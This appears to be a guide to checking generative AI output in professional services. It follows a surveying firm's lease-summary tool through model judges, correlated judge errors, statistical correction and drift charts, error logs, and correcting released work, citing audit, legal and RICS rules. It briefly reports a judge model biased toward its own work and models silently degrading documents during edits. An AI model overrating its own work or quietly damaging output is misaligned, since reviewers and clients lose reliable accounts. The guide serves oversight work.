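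A total score can hide a harmful change. Suppose the surveying firm has 200 test leases, and the current tool summarises 190 of them correctly. A new version gets 191 right because it fixes nine summaries but breaks eight, and all eight now omit a condition on the break right. Before adopting a new version, the firm should read every summary that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

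The score is also a poor estimate of the error rate in daily work, because a good test set contains more difficult leases than a normal month. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the test leases pass, the score will rise faster than real performance. The firm can guard against this by setting aside some test leases that the developers never see.

Tests run before a commit cover only the firm's own changes, not a supplier's updates to the underlying model. The FRC recommends that firms monitor such updates and control whether and how they reach the tools auditors use. The surveying firm could ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, and rerun the test set every week in case the model changes anyway.

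### How well model judges agree with experts

When errors are rare, a model judge can agree with experts most of the time and still be of little use. Suppose surveyors and a judge both check a random sample of 400 drafts. The surveyors find major errors in 16. The judge flags 26, including 12 of those 16. The judge and the surveyors agree on 382 drafts, or 95.5%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the surveyors on 384.

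Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two markers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The surveyors and the judge would agree on about 90% of drafts by chance, so kappa is (95.5 − 90) / (100 − 90), or about 0.55.

Published results for professional work are in a similar range. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had experts write yes-or-no criteria for marking answers to law and finance questions. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 as the judge had an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, about the same as the experts' kappa of 0.589 with each other. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.535. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of marking items, with an average kappa of 0.589. *AppellateGen* (2026) tested an AI judge against four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found a kappa of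 0.452 for the outcome category.

Automated checks depend on the quality of both the judge and the marking scheme. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) asked Korean lawyers and ten models whether an answer covered each legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it. The stronger models agreed well with the lawyers, while the weaker open models agreed with them much less. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that judges of Thai bar-exam essays agreed easily on the parts of the marking scheme with fixed answers but disagreed on interpretation.

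Automated judges can be too generous when they grade long work. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with experts on financial models, which are large spreadsheets that took professionals an average of 18 hours to build. With only a rough scoring guide, the judge's scores correlated at 0.20 with the experts' scores. A detailed marking scheme raised the correlation to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the AI systems' work. Experts graded only ten tasks, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

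Some judges are too strict instead. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to questions about statutes. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted, but passed only 3% of those they rejected. At the surveying firm, a judge like this would waste some of the reviewers' time but let few errors through. The raters were two of the paper's authors, not lawyers, and they had the official answers.

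A judge checking live lease summaries has no official answer to compare them with. It has to read the lease itself, and the first model may have got that same task wrong, so a high score in one of these studies does not guarantee a good result at the firm. The firm can still give the judge its performance criterion as a list of narrow questions, such as "Does the summary include every condition in the break clause?" *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers AI in finance, also recommends that firms keep the judge's version fixed and send an expert the cases where judges strongly disagree, instead of averaging the scores.

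### When the judge makes the same mistake

The lease tool might misread a duty to keep the shop in no worse condition as a duty to keep it in good repair. If the judge makes the same mistake, it will approve the summary.

Such shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. A model that graded others against its own answers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

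Using a judge from a different company may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but models from different companies still shared many. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. There is still a reason not to use a model to judge its own work. Krumdick and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge, left that model's own spreadsheets out of one analysis because of evidence that it was biased when evaluating itself.

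A panel of judges has the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel is worth with a standard formula, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

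**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

At the surveying firm, nine approvals of one summary would therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem. The firm also needs people to check some of the drafts the judge has approved, because the judge will not flag an error that both models miss.

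### Correcting a judge with a human-checked sample

A judge that makes mistakes can still help to estimate an error rate if the firm measures how far its verdicts differ from people's. Suppose the judge flags 7% of all the month's drafts. In the random sample of 400, it flags 6.5% and surveyors find major errors in 4%. The judge's rate in the sample is 2.5 percentage points too high, so the firm takes 2.5 points off its overall rate:

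**estimated error rate = judge's rate for all drafts + (people's rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)**

This gives 7% + (4% − 6.5%), or 4.5%. The method, called prediction-powered inference, works even if nobody knows why the judge is biased, but the sample must be random and come from the same drafts. A correction from last month's sample may be wrong if the tool, the judge or the mix of leases has since changed.

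The correction removes the judge's average bias but adds uncertainty of its own. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the uncertainty, which produce these approximate 95% intervals for the surveying firm:

| Method | Estimated error rate in drafts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all drafts | 7% | 6.2% to 7.8% |
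| People alone, 400 drafts | 4% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5% | 2.3% to 6.7% |
| The same, with the judge's scores given less weight | 4.2% | 2.6% to 5.8% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on a biased estimate, and checking more drafts does not reduce the bias. The simple correction removes the bias, but its interval is wider than the one from the surveyors' 400 checks alone. The judge and the surveyors disagree on 18 drafts in the sample, more than the 16 that contain errors, so the correction adds more uncertainty than the judge's extra checks remove.

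The last row uses PPI++, a refinement that weights the judge's scores to minimise the uncertainty. Here the weight is about 0.41, so the estimate is 4% + 0.41 × (7% − 6.5%), or 4.2%. The result is about as precise as one from 560 human checks. With a judge that found 15 of the 16 errors and raised only three false alarms, even the simple correction would be about as precise as 1,000 human checks.

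The firm could instead use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the earlier formula for checkers who miss errors and raise false alarms. It gives 4.7% here. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, prediction-powered inference produced less biased estimates and better intervals. They also proved that its variance is smaller in large samples.

All of these methods still need a reasonable number of human checks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few human labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 labels. The surveying firm needs far more than that, because if 4% of its drafts contain errors, a random sample of 15 has a 54% chance of including no drafts with errors.

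### Control charts

An estimate for one month does not show whether the tool is getting worse. A lasting change in performance is called drift, and the firm has to distinguish it from the ordinary variation between samples. A control chart plots the error rate in each month's sample between two limits, which the firm calculates from the average during a stable period:

**limits = average ± 3 × √(average × (1 − average) / sample size)**

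The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, so these are called three-sigma limits. With an average of 4% and a random sample of 300 drafts a month, the limits are about 0.6% and 7.4%. The firm expects to find about 12 faulty drafts and investigates if it finds 23 or more. It also investigates if it finds one or none, because the tool may have improved or the checkers may have stopped looking carefully. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 400 months.

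Limits that produce so few false alarms also make the chart slow to detect moderate changes. If the true error rate rises to 6%, a typical sample contains 18 faulty drafts, which is well within the limits. If reviewers still catch 75% of faulty drafts, the error rate in released summaries rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the firm releases 60 faulty summaries a month instead of 40. The chance of an alarm in any one month is about 14%, so the firm would wait about seven months on average for an alarm and release about 140 extra faulty summaries in that time.

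Larger samples narrow the limits. With about 860 drafts a month, the upper limit would be 6%, and roughly half the months at the new error rate would trigger an alarm.

### Cumulative charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, responds faster to small lasting changes because it adds up evidence from successive months. The firm chooses a reference number halfway between the 12 errors it expects at a 4% rate and the 18 it would expect at 6%. Each month it updates a running total, which never falls below zero:

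**new total = old total + errors found − 15**

Suppose the firm investigates when the total reaches 10, and the true error rate rises to 6% at the start of month 3:

| Month | Faulty drafts in 300 | Error rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 5.7% | 2 |
| 4 | 19 | 6.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 5.3% | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 6.7% | 12 |

Every month is within the control chart's limits, but the running total passes 10 in month 6. At a 6% error rate, the running total takes about four months on average to raise an alarm, compared with seven for the control chart, and false alarms are about as rare with either method. A control chart is still useful for detecting a sudden large failure, so a firm can run both from the same sample.

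The firm could also chart the share of drafts that the model judge flags. The judge reads all 4,000 drafts, so random variation is much smaller. If the judge normally flags 6.5% of drafts, the chart's upper limit is about 7.7%. When the true error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the judge in the example would flag about 7.9%, so the flagged share would probably exceed the limit in the first month.

This early warning works only if the judge stays the same. An update to the judge could raise its flag rate even when the drafts are no worse. The rate also might not change if the tool starts making a mistake that the judge shares. The human-checked sample is slower, but it can detect both problems.

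All these limits assume that errors occur independently. If the tool misreads one landlord's standard clause and 50 of that landlord's leases arrive in the same month, the error rate can jump even though the tool hasn't changed. The alarm is still worth investigating, but the firm should check which leases were wrong before concluding that performance has drifted.

### When to certify a tool again

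An alarm is one reason to recertify a tool. The surveying firm could watch for each of the FRC's five grounds for recertification in a different way:

| Ground for recertification | How the surveying firm might notice it |
|---|---|
| An update to a component or input materially alters performance | The weekly test set produces new mismatches after the supplier updates its model. |
| Staff will use the tool for something materially different | The usage log shows farm tenancies in a tool approved for shop leases. |
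| The firm observes a performance problem | The cumulative chart reaches its limit, or reviewers keep finding the same error. |
| Standards, regulatory guidance or internal policies change in a relevant way | The firm decides that every summary must cover restrictions on alterations. |
| A certain amount of time has passed | The review date in the firm's register of AI systems arrives. |

The time limit matters because the other four grounds depend on someone noticing a change. Whether staff may keep using the tool in the meantime is a separate decision.

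The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) suggests that large firms did not have a reliable way to notice such changes. It examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certified automated audit tools. Firms usually recertified a tool after a change, but they generally appeared to identify changes informally, relying on the person responsible for the tool. Two firms required that person to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. Only one firm required recertification at least every three years.

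Because none of the six formally measured how such tools affected audit quality, the FRC encouraged them to develop ways to do so. They could then concentrate on the tools that helped most and identify those that did not have the intended effect.

The review appeared in June 2025, but the firms supplied their evidence in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and other productivity aids, not for the audit tools under review. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how firms monitor generative AI now. The FRC's March 2026 guidance says that monitoring output quality, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour may give firms valuable information, but it does not report whether the six firms have begun this monitoring.

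## Handling an error found before release

Reviewers at the surveying firm catch about 120 faulty drafts a month, or six each working day. Suppose one is the summary of the retailer's shop lease. The surveyor has noted a break date of 24 March 2028, but the draft gives 24 June 2028, with 24 December 2027 as the last day for notice. If the surveyor is right, a retailer that relied on the draft could give notice three months late and lose the right to leave. The firm's automatic date check passed the draft because its notice deadline is exactly six months before its break date.

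The surveyor could simply type in the other date. But this would destroy the evidence of what the tool produced, and nobody would think to look for the same mistake elsewhere. If the surveyor had misread the lease, it would also make a correct summary wrong. A fuller procedure has seven steps:

1. Hold the summary and any report that contains it.
2. Preserve the draft, the prompt, the lease and the version of the tool.
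3. Settle whether the draft or the surveyor is right.
4. Grade the error as major or minor. A wrong break date is major.
5. Correct the summary.
6. Check the correction and everything that depends on it.
7. Log the finding, whichever side was right.

### Holding the document and preserving the evidence

The hold has to cover everything that uses the draft. A colleague may already have copied the break date into a table in a portfolio report, and the table will stay wrong after the surveyor corrects the summary. Having the software block release while a discrepancy is unresolved is safer than relying on an email, which somebody with a deadline may not read.

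The surveyor then preserves the draft before anyone changes it. A language model can return a different summary for the same prompt, so the firm may be unable to reproduce the mistake. The saved record should also include the passages that the software sent to the model, so the firm can tell whether the model misread the break clause or never received it. Ideally the system saves all this for every summary, and the surveyor only has to prevent its deletion. The copies need protection, since Pullinger and Rowlands require firms to limit access to confidential data to staff who strictly need it.

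### Settling who is right

The surveyor starts by rereading the break clause and the definitions it uses. The tenant may leave on the last day of the fifth year of the term. The term began on 25 March 2023, so the break date is 24 March 2028. The landlord and tenant signed the lease late, on 25 June 2023, and the model seems to have counted five years from then. The draft is wrong, but the lease file could have shown something else:

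| What the file shows | Result | What happens to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model counted from the date of signature | Error | The surveyor corrects it |
| A later deed, uploaded with the lease, moved the break date to 24 June 2028, and the surveyor had not read it | Objection overturned | It stays as it is |
| A later deed that nobody uploaded moved the break date to 24 September 2028 | Error, and the surveyor was wrong too | The surveyor corrects it from the deed |
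| The break clause gives 24 March and a schedule to the lease gives 24 June | Unresolved | The firm holds it and asks a specialist |

Rereading is worthwhile because people often improve an answer on a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer 709 multiple-choice maths questions, then showed them their answers and let them revise. The people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Four of the models became slightly less accurate, and the fifth improved by half a percentage point. The people were not experts and the five models are old, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern in two GPT-5 models. Asking the tool to recheck the break date it gave is therefore unlikely to settle whether the date is right unless the surveyor also gives it new information, such as a missing deed.

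If the discrepancy is minor and the lease is clear, the surveyor who found it can settle it alone. A second surveyor should decide on a possible major error, because the first has already formed a view. Suppose reviewers raise 150 possible major errors a month and are wrong about 30. Second opinions at ten minutes each would take 25 hours, compared with more than 900 hours to review 4,000 drafts at 14 minutes each.

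The second surveyor should see both dates without knowing which came from the AI, because an AI label can distort a correction, as Goulas and colleagues found with teachers.

Some discrepancies need a specialist. If a clause and a schedule in a lease give different dates, this is a question of legal interpretation, and the firm should ask a property solicitor. For audits, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 220* (2021) suggests consulting others about complex or unfamiliar issues, significant risks and unusual transactions. Advisers need all the relevant facts and enough knowledge, seniority and experience, and can come from outside the firm if it lacks the expertise. The solicitor would likewise need the whole lease, any later deeds and both readings, because the surveyor may have picked out the wrong clause.

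### How auditors resolve differences of opinion

Auditors may not issue a report while a difference of opinion remains unresolved. *ISA (UK) 220* requires the engagement partner to make sure that the team resolves the difference through the firm's procedure, records the conclusion and acts on it. The partner may not date the report until then, and an undated report cannot be issued. The partner must also emphasise that staff can raise concerns without fear of reprisal, because the rule is of little use if juniors keep their doubts to themselves.

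Some audits also have an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team, who evaluates the team's most significant judgements. The FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 2* (2021) requires this reviewer to have enough time and authority. A former engagement partner must wait at least two years before reviewing the same audit. If the reviewer has told the partner of concerns about a significant judgement, the review is incomplete and the partner cannot date the report.

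For audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, the firm must also have a procedure for resolving disagreements between the partner and the reviewer. A partner who is unhappy with the outcome can take legal advice or, where the law allows, withdraw from the audit.

The American rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, the firm refers differences in professional judgement to somebody with the authority to resolve them, and resolves them before it issues the report. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026).

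One lease summary does not justify appointing a quality reviewer, but the surveying firm can adopt the central rule that nobody releases a document with an unresolved discrepancy. It should name someone to settle disagreements between surveyors, other than the person who promised the client a delivery date. It also has to keep a record. The ACCA's *Q4 Audit Monitoring Review* found cases in which audit teams had neither documented the judgements behind their opinion nor shown that they had carried out the required consultation.

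### Why overturned objections belong in the log

When the surveyor turns out to be wrong, the summary needs no change, but the firm still needs a record that the objection was overturned so that it can measure both the tool and the reviewers. If it counts all 150 objections as errors, it will conclude that reviewers caught major errors in 3.75% of drafts, when the true figure is 3%.

If colleagues overturn 30 of the 150 objections, reviewers are right 80% of the time when they object. A surveyor who is right only half the time may need training, or may have the hardest leases. If the share overturned suddenly rises from 20% to 60%, either the reviewers are objecting to correct work or the people who settle the objections have started to defer to the tool. A firm that logged only confirmed errors could not see this change.

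A mistaken objection can also help the firm find errors that the reviewer has already introduced. A surveyor who misunderstands how a landlord's leases define the term may have "corrected" other summaries that were right, so the firm should recheck that surveyor's changes to the same clause. If the firm adds wrong corrections to its test set, they become wrong reference answers.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recognises this risk. Its *Human review* advises organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning reviewers' decisions, for example where a reviewer has gone rogue. The guidance covers AI decisions that affect people, so it does not directly govern summaries of a company's leases, but reviewers can make the same mistakes with both.

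If the surveyor's objection was overruled but correct, and the client lost money, the log could embarrass the firm by showing that somebody had noticed the error. It would also show who overruled the objection and why. If they had good reasons at the time, the firm is probably better off with that record than without one.

### Editing, regenerating or starting again

Once the firm knows that the draft is wrong, it can repair it in three ways:

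| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by hand | A few facts are wrong and the right answers are clear | The surveyor changes one entry and misses another that depends on it |
| Regenerate | Errors run through the draft, or the tool lacked a document | The new draft contains errors that the old one did not |
| Redo without AI | The tool cannot read the source or keeps repeating a mistake | The work takes longer, and people make mistakes too |

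The shop-lease summary needs only an edit by hand, but the surveyor must change both the break date and the notice deadline. If the surveyor corrects only the break date, the notice deadline will remain 24 December 2027 and the retailer will still give notice three months late. Software should rerun its fixed rules after every edit. This time the rule on dates would catch the mismatch.

Regenerating the summary gives the surveyor a new draft that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the firm regenerates all 120 faulty drafts and the reviewers check only the entry they objected to in each. If 4% of the new drafts contain a different major error, about five more faulty summaries go out each month, which raises the total from 40 to 45 and breaches the 1% tolerance. Reviewing all 120 again for 14 minutes each would take 28 hours.

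Models often damage correct material when they revise a document. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents that write long research reports. The agents made about 90% of the changes that simulated users requested. But an average of 31% of the points covered in the earlier version got worse or disappeared after a request about content, and 21% did even when the request was only about format.

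A separate editing model reduced the share of points damaged in one agent's reports from about 30% to 11%, but the citations still became much less accurate. These rates are probably too high for the surveying firm, because some of the agents ran on small or older models and a two-page lease summary is simpler than those reports. Chen and colleagues also found that agents did less damage when one request covered several points, so a surveyor who finds four errors should list them all in one instruction. *Seq@K* (2026) likewise found that a revision could satisfy every comment and still fail because it broke something that had been right.

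The damage builds up if a document goes through many rounds of editing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields of work and then reverse each edit, which should have restored the original. The three best models scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the original after one edit and reversal, and 71% to 81% after ten. File-editing tools did not help the four models tested with them. The edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again, were harder than changing a date, and newer models have since come out. The type of damage still matters to a reviewer, because it consisted of a few severe errors in documents that otherwise looked intact.

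If the surveying firm does regenerate, it can limit the risk by regenerating only the section on the break right and using ordinary code to insert it, so that the rest of the text stays the same. The reviewer then has to check the new section and confirm that it agrees with the others. If the tool rewrites the whole summary, software can highlight what changed, but the reviewer should recheck every changed passage against the lease.

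The instruction should also state what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether models fixed errors planted in answers. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 81.7% of the time with no feedback, 84.9% after a vague objection and 90.9% after a more specific one. "Count the five years from the start of the term, not from the date of signature" is therefore a better instruction than "the break date is wrong". If the surveyor already knows the right date and nothing else needs changing, typing it in is safer than giving either instruction.

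Starting again without AI makes sense when the source is a poor scan covered in handwriting, or when two regenerated drafts have repeated the same mistake. The surveyor should work from the lease without looking at the failed draft, because its dates could influence the new summary. A colleague still needs to review the result. The ICO suggests that organisations prepare a fallback in case reviewers doubt the whole system, and agree how long they will use it while developers fix the problem. For the surveying firm, this means knowing how many summaries its staff could write by hand in a week.

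### Checking the correction

Someone other than the person who made the correction should check it against the lease and then lift the hold. They also need to open the version that will go to the client, because a firm can easily correct one copy of a summary and send another. Both the FRC and the PCAOB require audit firms to implement an agreed conclusion as well as reach it.

Forvis Mazars told Accounting Today that on some engagements its reviewers use a checklist to consider whether people have reviewed the AI outputs and dealt with any discrepancies the AI found. The firm expects its professionals to be able to defend the content to a regulator or a court as if they had drafted it without AI. Before lifting the hold, a surveyor could apply the same test by asking whether they could explain the break date from the lease alone.

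### When one error should widen the check

A major error justifies rechecking the whole summary. As the stratified sample showed, errors are concentrated in difficult leases, so a lease with one error is more likely than average to contain others. The kind of error shows where to look first. If the model counted from the date of signature, it may also have got the rent review dates and the end date of the lease wrong. If the tool read the wrong file or skipped several pages, every entry is in doubt.

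The firm should check any other summaries in which the same cause could have produced the same error. Suppose the shop lease follows a landlord's standard form, and the firm has summarised 60 leases on that form this month. The 25 summaries it has already released need a look-back. It puts the other 35 on hold while a surveyor compares each break date with the lease, which takes less than two hours at three minutes each.

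The surveyor finds nine more wrong dates, all in leases that the parties signed after the term had begun. In the other 26, the term began on the day of signature, so the tool got the right answer by the wrong method. A random check of only five of the 35 would have had about a 20% chance of finding nothing wrong. With so few summaries, it is better to check them all.

The search should cover the leases themselves, because a summary may omit the wording that caused the mistake. It should also cover similar clauses from other landlords and allow for words the software has misread in scanned text. A single transposed digit with no obvious cause doesn't justify holding 35 documents, but it may if the log already contains two similar errors from the same week.

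### What to put in the error log

The log entry for the shop lease might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and date found | Shop lease summary, with the date and the reviewer's name |
| Tool | Versions of the model and the prompt, with a link to the saved draft and lease |
| How the firm found it | The surveyor's own notes, made before opening the draft |
| Output | Break date 24 June 2028, last day for notice 24 December 2027 |
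| Reviewer's finding | Break date 24 March 2028, last day for notice 24 September 2027 |
| Evidence | The break clause and the definition of the term |
| Decision | Error. The names of both surveyors and their reasons |
| Kind and severity | Faulty reasoning, major |
| Repair | Both dates edited by hand. The names of the editor and the checker |
| Wider check | 35 unreleased summaries checked, nine more errors. 25 released summaries passed on for a look-back |
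| Suspected cause | The tool counts from the date of signature |

The "decision" field needs at least three options: error, objection overturned and unresolved. Errors the firm planted to test reviewers need a label so that nobody counts them as real. Software can fill in the tool, document and date fields. If surveyors have to type all eleven fields six times a day, they will soon go back to correcting drafts without telling anyone.

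The ICO expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. It also expects them to record what the reviewer did to challenge or override the decision, and what the reviewer considered in reaching their own. An entry that gives only the old and new break dates would fall short of this. If the surveyor also records that the lease defines the break date by the start of the term, a colleague can test the reasoning months later. *ISA (UK) 220* similarly requires auditors to document the scope and conclusions of each consultation and how they implemented those conclusions.

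### Telling the client that an output is unusable

RICS also requires the firm to notify the client in writing, with reasons, if an output cannot reasonably serve its purpose. The corrected shop-lease summary would not normally need such a notice, because the surveyor can conclude that it serves its purpose now that the dates are right. But if a repairs schedule is illegible and the landlord has no clean copy, the surveyor may have to conclude that the AI summary of the schedule cannot reasonably serve its purpose.

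Pullinger and Rowlands make no exception for an unusable draft that the firm replaces before the client sees it. On a strict reading, the firm would therefore have to send a notice even if a surveyor has since summarised the schedule by hand. Sending one takes little effort, so a cautious firm would do so whenever a surveyor has formally decided that an output is unusable. The duty appears to apply equally when a surveyor finds an output unusable in a dip sample.

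The client should know about the firm's use of AI before receiving the notice. RICS firms must tell clients in writing beforehand when they will use AI and for what purpose. Their terms of engagement must also explain how a client can contest its use, seek redress and, where possible, opt out.

For the repairs schedule, the firm might write: "We used an AI system to summarise the repairs schedule in your lease. We have concluded that you cannot rely on that summary, because parts of the handwritten text are illegible. Please do not plan or price any repairs from it. We have asked the landlord for a clearer copy and will summarise the schedule ourselves when it arrives." A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not be enough, because the client would not learn what the firm concluded about this summary or why.

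## Correcting work that has already been released

The surveying firm has already sent clients 25 summaries of leases on the landlord's standard form, and any of them may contain a break date that the tool wrongly counted from the date of signature. The tool made that mistake in nine of the 35 drafts that the firm had not yet sent. At the same rate, about six of the 25 summaries would have been wrong as drafts. If reviewers caught three-quarters of those, one or two wrong summaries have gone out.

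Suppose a surveyor rereads all 25 leases and finds one wrong summary, for a café chain. The chain has three weeks left to give notice, but its summary shows nearly four months.

### The order of action

1. Stop anyone else relying on the wrong information.
2. Establish what is wrong, who has received it and what they have done with it.
3. Notify the client and anyone else the firm has a duty to tell.
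4. Correct the document or withdraw it.
5. Run a look-back for the same error in earlier work.
6. Settle redress with anyone who has lost money.

The steps overlap, but the first should not wait for the others. The firm can warn the café chain before it knows why the tool failed. It could telephone and then email: "Please do not rely on the break date or the notice deadline in our summary of your lease. We are checking both and will confirm the right dates by four o'clock today." If the summary turns out to be right, the warning will have delayed the client by an afternoon.

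The firm needs the same records to establish the facts as it would before release. It also has to find out who else received the summary, since the café chain may have forwarded it to a bank. If the firm doesn't yet know what caused the error, it should say so, because a confident explanation that turns out to be wrong would be a second error to correct.

The firm should put a new date on the corrected summary, list what changed and ask recipients to destroy the old version. If it replaces the file on its client website without telling anyone, the wrong deadline will stay in the café chain's calendar. Withdrawing the whole document is safer when the firm cannot yet tell which parts are sound, or when the error undermines the main conclusion.

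### What lawyers must tell courts and clients

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that US states adapt for their own lawyers. Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires them to correct any false statement of material fact or law they have already made to it. A lawyer who cited an invented case in good faith did not knowingly make a false statement, but must correct the record after learning that the case is invented. This duty lasts until the proceedings end and overrides client confidentiality, so the lawyer must make the correction even if the client objects.

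The ABA's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires a lawyer to promptly inform a current client of a material error. An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably cause the client to consider dismissing the lawyer even without any harm. A wrong notice deadline meets the first test. An invented citation that embarrasses the client in court could meet the second, even if the client wins. The lawyer may consult a colleague or an insurer first, and may sometimes try to fix the error before telling the client if this does not take too long. Under the opinion, the duty does not extend to former clients.

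Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duties to generative AI. Before filing AI output, lawyers must review it and correct any errors, including invented cases, misleading arguments and missing authorities. Vaquill AI, which sells American legal data, notes that the opinion also requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use.

Some American courts have since added their own requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has amended its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate. According to Vaquill AI, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a general certification rule for AI, while the Ninth Circuit ordered one firm to certify its filings for two years.

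In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) forbids solicitors from misleading the court or a client, including by omission. Its code of conduct requires them to be honest and open with clients when things go wrong. If a client suffers loss or harm, the solicitor must put matters right if possible and explain fully and promptly what has happened. Solicitors must also promptly report anything they reasonably believe could be a serious breach of the rules, either directly or through their firm's compliance officer. A letter that misleads a judge might qualify, but a wrong page number is very unlikely to. The SRA made clear in a warning notice in August 2026 that these obligations apply to AI-assisted work.

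A solicitor who has made a costly mistake has a personal interest in how the client reacts. The firm may therefore have to tell the client to take independent advice about a claim, and may have to stop acting if its interests conflict with the client's.

### When an auditor learns something after signing

An auditor has no general duty to keep checking a company's accounts after they are issued, but ISA (UK) 560 requires the auditor to act on learning of a fact that might have changed the audit report if known at the time. The auditor must discuss the fact with the company's management and board, determine whether the accounts need amending, and ask what the company intends to do. If the company amends the accounts, the auditor checks the amendment, reviews how the company is informing people who have the old version, and issues a new report. If the company should act and refuses, the auditor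 must try to prevent further reliance on the original report.

The PCAOB's standard AS 2905 has a similar procedure for American listed companies. If the client will not make the necessary disclosure, the auditor may have to notify regulators and people known to be relying on the report.

An AI error in audit work does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. Suppose an auditor discovers that the FRC's hypothetical contract tool skipped every contract longer than 100 pages. The company may have recorded all that revenue correctly, but the auditor lacks the evidence to say so. The auditor first has to decide whether the rest of the work still supports the opinion and, if it doesn't, test the skipped contracts. The procedure for correcting the accounts applies only if those tests reveal a misstatement. The PCAOB has a separate standard, AS 2901, for deficiencies that auditors find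 after they have reported, and a rewritten version takes effect on 15 December 2026, with QC 1000.

The accounting profession's international code of ethics forbids accountants who write consulting reports to be knowingly associated with materially false or misleading information, and requires them to take steps to end any such association they discover. RICS firms must have a complaints procedure that gives clients access to independent dispute resolution. If the surveying firm made a written decision on the reliability of the café chain's summary, it should also replace that decision, since the original conclusion was wrong.

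### Telling the insurer

Professional indemnity insurance usually covers claims made against the firm during the policy year, and later claims arising from circumstances the firm reported that year. The surveying firm should therefore notify its insurer as soon as it finds the wrong break date, even though the café chain can still serve its break notice in time. If the firm waits until after renewal, the old insurer may say the notification came too late, and the new insurer may say the firm knew about the problem before it bought the policy.

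Policies also commonly forbid a firm to admit liability or offer compensation without the insurer's consent. The firm can still tell the client at once that the date is wrong and what the right one is, and leave the question of who pays until the insurer has replied. A lawyer cannot leave a false citation before a court while waiting for the insurer's reply.

### False authorities in court documents

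On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers noticed false citations in it. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), the partner Andrew Dietderich learned of the problem on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. His letter came with about 40 corrections to several documents, for errors that included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

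According to Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, the firm rechecked every filing in the matter and found more clerical errors but no other AI errors. It filed a corrected motion with the changes marked. Dietderich took personal responsibility and telephoned the opposing lawyers to thank them and apologise. He told the judge that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that its ordinary citation check had also failed. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the firm was considering changes to its training and review. None of these April reports mentions a sanction, though Above the Law estimates that the mistakes delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks.

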